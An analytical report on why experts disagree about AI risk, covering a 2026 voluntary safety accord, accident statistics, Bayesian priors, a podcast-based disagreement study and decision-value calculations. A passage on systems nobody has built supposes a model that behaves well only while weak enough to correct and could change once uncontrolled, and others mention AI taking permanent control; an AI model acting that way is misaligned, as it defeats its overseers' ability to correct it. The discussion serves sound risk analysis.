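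Evidence about reward-seeking, or about whether monitoring works, bears more directly on how dangerous powerful AI would be once it arrived. Its effect on the two camps is harder to see, because surveys seldom ask the same people about that danger before and after a result. The Forecasting Research Institute could go back to the participants in its earlier studies and ask separately when they expect powerful AI and how dangerous they think it would be if it arrived in a given year. If their dates have converged since 2023 but their estimates of the danger have not, further progress on benchmarks will do little to reduce their disagreement.

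## Disputes that research cannot settle in advance, and how to act on them

Even if researchers answered every question they can study today, people would still disagree about AI risk. Part of the disagreement depends on choices that governments and companies haven't made, on accidents, and on AI systems that don't exist yet. The rest comes from assumptions and values that people hold before they look at any evidence. Research can help a little with each of these, but people often have to make decisions before it does.

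### Choices about rules and speed

On September 29, 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a one-page accord on AI safety with President Trump. It calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The standards are voluntary, and *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

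Research on AI systems could not have shown in August whether the companies would sign the accord, or show now whether a law will follow. The accord refers only vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a success that left little more to do.

The companies also disagree about whether to slow down. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI* (2026) describes Amodei's plan for the leading companies to coordinate with help from democratic governments, which would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants development to go slower than it could, but not to stop. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposes a coordinated slowdown. More evidence might change these positions, but the pace of development will depend on what the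 companies and their governments decide.

Research can still estimate what each choice would do. Sarma and colleagues point out that a 20% chance of some event tells decision-makers little about whether their own actions would change it, and recommend asking for forecasts under different policies. Suppose an expert gives an 8% chance of catastrophe if audits stay voluntary and 6% if a law requires them, and considers the two equally likely. The overall estimate is 7%. Learning whether the law will pass would remove a variance of 0.01² = 0.0001 out of 0.0651, or less than 0.2%. By that measure the law hardly matters, but a legislature that passed it would cut the risk by two percentage points. A small scenario share is therefore no reason to neglect policy. (The 8% and 6% have to describe the effect of the law itself, not what its passage would reveal.)

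Forecasts can also help people coordinate their choices. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about the growth of computing power. The semiconductor industry then adopted it as a shared target and invested to keep up with it. A forecast of when AI will need stronger controls could serve a similar purpose if companies and regulators planned around the same date.

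Some choices determine what researchers will be able to study. ABC News reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. If the companies keep that commitment, evaluators will be able to investigate questions that only the companies can answer today, such as how much a chip shortage limits automated research.

### The timing of accidents and breakthroughs

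Suppose a certain kind of serious AI accident happens at random, once every ten years on average. Someone who knew this rate exactly would still have a 90% range of six months to 30 years for the time until the next accident, and more research on the rate could not narrow it.

In practice the rate is uncertain too. If no such accident has happened in ten years, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 a year, since even at that rate there is a 5% chance of ten years without one. The record rules out very frequent accidents but is compatible with one every three or four years. It is also weak evidence about future systems, which will have different abilities and more opportunities to cause harm.

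Near misses are more common, so they provide more data. With 100 recorded, an analyst could estimate their rate to within about 20%. The analyst would also need to know what fraction turn into accidents, which is harder to estimate and may change as AI improves. Even so, a good record would show whether the danger is growing. The federal rules OpenAI has proposed include incident reporting requirements, which would help build such a record.

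Breakthroughs are harder to bound because each happens only once. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord notes that nine years ago there were no large language models, and that the core technology could change as much again by 2035. Funders can probably bring a breakthrough forward by paying more people to look for it, but they can't choose the year. A plan that depends on a particular discovery by a set date needs an alternative in case the discovery comes late.

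### Systems that nobody has built

Safety work on the most capable AI systems has to begin before there is clear evidence of the abilities that would make them dangerous. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "evidence dilemma". It responds by assuming approximate continuity, meaning that general abilities will not jump far as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time, but each generation of AI would be similar enough to the next that developers could test their methods on it and find mistakes before those became catastrophic.

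This is the best argument for studying weaker systems, and researchers can partly check it by counting how many safety findings from one generation of models still hold in the next.

| Chance that a finding carries over to the next generation | After 3 generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 60% |
| 80% | 51% | 11% |

The table treats each step as independent. Even at 95% per step, a finding from today's models would be a weak basis for confidence about a system ten generations later. Shah and colleagues therefore plan for the next few increases in scale and leave superintelligence for later work.

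A record of good behavior by earlier models could also fail to predict the most important case, the first model too capable for its developers to correct. Every model in the record would have been weak enough to correct. If that was the only reason they behaved well, behavior could change suddenly even while abilities grew gradually.

Researchers can imitate part of this situation by having non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, while experts check the results. This would show how quickly supervision gets worse as the gap in ability widens. But the experts would still be in control, so the experiment can't show what a model would do if nobody controlled it. People who disagree about that may learn the answer only when someone builds such a model.

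### Starting assumptions

Some people start from the view that the world usually changes slowly, and others expect AI to break that pattern. Short-term evidence seldom brings them together. Under Bayes' theorem, evidence multiplies a person's odds by how much more likely it is under one view than the other. If two people interpret the evidence in the same way, their odds are multiplied by the same factor, so the ratio between them never changes.

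Suppose one person gives a 50% chance that AI will transform the world abruptly and another gives 1%.

| Strength of the evidence for abrupt change | First person | Second person | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1% | 49 |
| Factor of 10 | 91% | 9% | 82 |
| Factor of 100 | 99% | 50% | 49 |
| Factor of 1,000 | 99.9% | 91% | 9 |

Fairly strong evidence at first widens the gap between the two sides. After evidence that is a hundred times more likely under one view than the other, they are as far apart as when they started. Most results that arrive within a year or two are much weaker evidence than that.

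People may also disagree about what the evidence means. Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasting to what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic field, where researchers share no standard for what counts as evidence or even which questions to ask. More data may not settle disputes in such a field until somebody finds a better way to frame them.

Still, the history of timelines shows that starting assumptions can change with enough evidence. Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that people with long timelines used to see no sign of AGI within 30 years, whereas many now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 over a five-year period. These people changed their views about how soon AGI would arrive, not how dangerous it would be. Historians could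 also test whether the world usually changes slowly by measuring how quickly earlier technologies transformed it. But both sides would first have to agree on which technologies are comparable to AI, which is a large part of their disagreement.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Two people can agree on every forecast and still give different chances of catastrophe. Suppose both see a 1% chance that AI causes human extinction and a further 10% chance that it permanently takes control but keeps people healthy and comfortable. If only one of them considers the second outcome a catastrophe, that person will report 11% and the other 1%. A survey can reveal the source of this difference by asking about each outcome separately, but it can't determine how bad a comfortable life without control would be.

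People also disagree about how much risk the benefits of AI justify. Sarma and colleagues note that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecasts and still weigh security against innovation differently.

Research can help where a value judgment rests on a factual belief. Someone may accept humans losing control to AI because they expect it to treat people well, and evidence that casts doubt on this could change their mind. An interviewer can check by asking whether they would still accept the loss of control if that expectation were wrong. If they would, the remaining disagreement calls for negotiation or a vote.

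### Where podcast guests disagree

If values explained most of the disagreement about AI risk, better evidence would do little to reduce it. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) looked for the sources of this disagreement in the Lex Fridman Podcast, which has long interviews with many well-known AI researchers and executives. They have since extended the study to episodes from April 2018 to March 2026.

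The researchers used two AI models to break each guest's arguments into conclusions and premises, and a third to compare the results and make the final decision. Each premise was a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment. They then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. The models classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory. For nearly all of these, they identified the conflicting premises and separated the root disagreements from those that would disappear if another were resolved.

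| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 29% | 40% |
| Forecasts | 11% | 26% |
| Facts | 39% | 19% |
| Value judgments | 17% | 11% |

The few remaining disagreements are about definitions. Optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about what AI will do and why. They disagreed less about present facts or values than the number of such premises would suggest. Debates about jobs were similar, and almost half of their root disagreements were about forecasts. Values mattered more in debates about AI companions. For example, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman questioned whether talking to a chatbot is as valuable as human contact, but did not dispute the claim by its creator, Eugenia Kuyda, that it can reduce loneliness.

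One pair consists of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who considers the catastrophic risks overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. The models found seven disagreements between them and traced these to three roots:

- Will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up?
- Could well-behaved AI systems stop rogue ones?
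- Does the historical pattern of people finding countermeasures to new technologies apply when there may be no second chance?

Koçak and colleagues call these specific, researchable questions. The questions are factual, but they may not be answered in time. Weaker systems can offer hints about the first two, but a full answer may require building the systems in question. The third depends largely on which historical cases count as comparable. Research may therefore be unable to settle a dispute before a decision is due, even when the dispute is entirely about causes and forecasts.

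The study has several limits. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and what they say in public may differ from what they think. About three quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise, which the AI models had to infer, and 43% of the value judgments were unstated. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they checked them against AI-written summaries, not the original interviews. The human checks also did not cover the later step of classifying disagreements, which produced the figures in the table.

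Some value disagreements may not show up as contradictions. LeCun and Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but the method would not reveal how small a chance of it each would accept in exchange for the benefits of AI. The adversarial collaboration by Rosenberg and colleagues, whose participants had two months to question one another, also found little sign of a moral conflict. That supports the main result for disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is, but it is weaker evidence that values matter little to what people want done about it.

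### What an answer is worth to a decision

Whether a dispute is worth settling depends on what people would do differently afterward. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is how much better a decision would turn out, on average, if the decision-maker knew the answer before choosing. If L is the loss from taking action a when the unknown quantity is r, then

EVPI = min over a of E[L(a, r)] − E[min over a of L(a, r)]

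The first term is the expected loss from the best action chosen without knowing r. The second is the average loss if the decision-maker learns r and then picks the best action for it.

Suppose an AI disaster would do $1,000 billion of damage, and its probability is equally likely to be 1% or 20%. A government can spend $2 billion on a precaution that halves the risk. The table gives the expected losses in billions of dollars, including the cost of the precaution.

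| | Risk is 1% | Risk is 20% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 200 | 105 |
| Take the $2 billion precaution | 7 | 102 | 54.5 |

The precaution is the better choice in both columns, so learning the true risk would not change the decision. The expected loss would still be 54.5, which makes the EVPI zero. The government should not pay anything for a study that narrows the range, at least for this decision.

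Now suppose the only precaution available costs $50 billion and also halves the risk.

| | Risk is 1% | Risk is 20% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 200 | 105 |
| Take the $50 billion precaution | 55 | 150 | 102.5 |

Without more information, taking the precaution is slightly better. But if the government learned the true risk first, it would do nothing at 1% and act at 20%, for an average loss of (10 + 150) / 2 = $80 billion. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is therefore 102.5 − 80 = $22.5 billion, almost half the cost of the precaution. A study that gave the right answer 80% of the time would still be worth $13 billion.

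The beliefs are the same in both examples, so a study would change them equally. Rosenberg and colleagues' value-of-information metric measures only that change, so a question can score well and still be useless for a given decision.

To find out whether a range matters, one can calculate the risk at which a precaution just pays for itself:

Break-even risk = cost / (share of the risk removed × damage)

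The break-even probability is 0.4% for the $2 billion precaution and 10% for the $50 billion one. Only the second lies between 1% and 20%, so only the $50 billion precaution is in dispute. If a skeptic put the risk at 0.12%, the cheaper precaution would be in dispute too, and everyone could support it only if it cost less than $600 million.

The same reasoning may help explain why companies that disagree about the danger could all sign the White House accord. Hiring auditors costs little compared with a coordinated slowdown, which could be worthwhile if the risk is 20% but not if it is 1%. Research that narrows the range of risk estimates is therefore more useful in the debate about slowing down than in deciding whether to hire auditors.

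Waiting for a study can make a precaution less effective. Suppose the $50 billion precaution removes only a quarter of the risk if the government waits for the study. At a risk of 20%, acting late then costs 50 + 150 = $200 billion, no better than doing nothing. The average loss from waiting is (10 + 200) / 2 = $105 billion, compared with $102.5 billion from acting immediately, so even a perfect study would not be worth waiting for.

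### Planning for a wide range of dates

Waiting to learn when transformative AI will arrive is especially risky, because the date may become clear only when it is too late to prepare. Ord therefore argues that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones, spreading their probability over many years and planning for all of them.

Ord gives two reasons for a wide range. Many intelligent and well-informed people disagree, and a narrow range would imply that almost everyone outside it is mistaken. Many of these people are also very uncertain. When Ord wrote the essay, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who is known for short timelines, had a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord has a median of 2038, and an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away, for AI that could take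 over the world if misaligned and that doubles the pace of science and technology.

A single date doesn't show how widely the possibilities are spread. Kokotajlo's distribution gave a 28% chance that such AI would arrive during the current US presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later. On these numbers, a government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong. Ord warns officials against choosing whichever credible date they prefer, which would be like a mayor ignoring a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year because it probably won't.

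Ord wants governments to do more to prepare for an early arrival of transformative AI, when the world would be least ready. But specialists who already work on AI risk may be neglecting a late arrival. By 2035, different companies could be leading the field, China could have built up its own chip industry, and public opinion about AI could have changed completely. Plans that rely on today's politicians and companies would then be of little use. A late arrival would also leave time for slow projects to succeed, such as founding a research field or writing a book. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an impact and that there is a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value.

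Someone could accept all of Ord's probabilities and still think most specialists should concentrate on the possibility that AI arrives early. If it does, fewer people will have worked on the problem, and the danger may be greater. It is also easier to make useful plans for a world that resembles today's. Work aimed at an early arrival may remain useful if AI comes late, while a project that takes ten years is useless if AI comes in three.

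Suppose a year of work aimed at an early arrival does 5 units of good if AI arrives within five years and 0.5 if it arrives later. With Ord's probabilities, its expected value is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.4. To match it, a year spent on a slow project that does good only if AI arrives late would have to do 1.4 / 0.8 = 1.75 units of good in that case. If the chance of an early arrival is 50%, the slow project would have to do 5.5 units.

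Ord agrees that early work is more neglected and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late, but thinks some slow projects grow enough to make up for it. One example is Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009 to encourage people to donate to effective charities, and which more than 10,000 people have joined. But this example was chosen in hindsight because it succeeded, and the average new organization achieves much less. The case for slow projects is therefore strongest for people who have an unusually good opportunity or skills suited to a slow project.

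It has also become weaker for anyone who trusts the forecasters Ord cites. The AI Futures Project's November estimate gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts before 2028. If that is right, a book begun now would keep at most 65% of its value, and less if we include the chance that such AI arrives between 2028 and 2031. Ord's more basic advice to plan for several dates still holds, because the forecast leaves at least a 35% chance that such AI arrives later.

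### Acting before experts agree

Sarma and colleagues, who reviewed AGI forecasts for the research organization RAND, also advise governments not to wait for a consensus. Defense planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and the researchers recommend treating AGI the same way. They look for measures that would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as building technical expertise within government and the ability to evaluate AI systems. For these measures, the EVPI of the arrival date is close to zero.

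Other measures make sense only if AI arrives soon or only if it arrives late. Strict near-term safety requirements, for example, make sense only if it arrives soon. If they come too early or are badly designed, they can favor large companies over small ones and hold back useful research. According to the review, these harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the innovations that never happened. If these harms are ignored, an appeal to a possible catastrophe could justify almost any amount of spending. Better forecasts are worth funding here because the case for these measures depends on when AI arrives.

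The review recommends deciding in advance which observations should prompt governments to reconsider their plans. The two it suggests are AI completing software projects that take several weeks and AI automating more than half of AI research. The trigger should vary by policy. Security measures should depend on what a model can do in tests before its release, while help for workers can depend on actual job losses. But retraining programs and unemployment insurance take years to set up, so governments would have to build them before the losses appear.

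A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. Suppose a government acts when AI can complete software tasks that take a person two weeks, or about 80 working hours, and wants to be ready before AI can complete tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours. If the length of tasks doubles every four months, the 4.6 doublings between those points would take about 19 months. A law that takes two years to pass and put into effect would then come too late, but legislators could avoid this by passing it in advance, to take effect when AI reaches the trigger.

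Whoever acts on a trigger must also be able to observe it. Benchmark results are often public, but the share of research that AI has automated is known mainly inside the companies. Governments that want to use that share as a trigger need access to the companies' data well before it reaches the trigger level.
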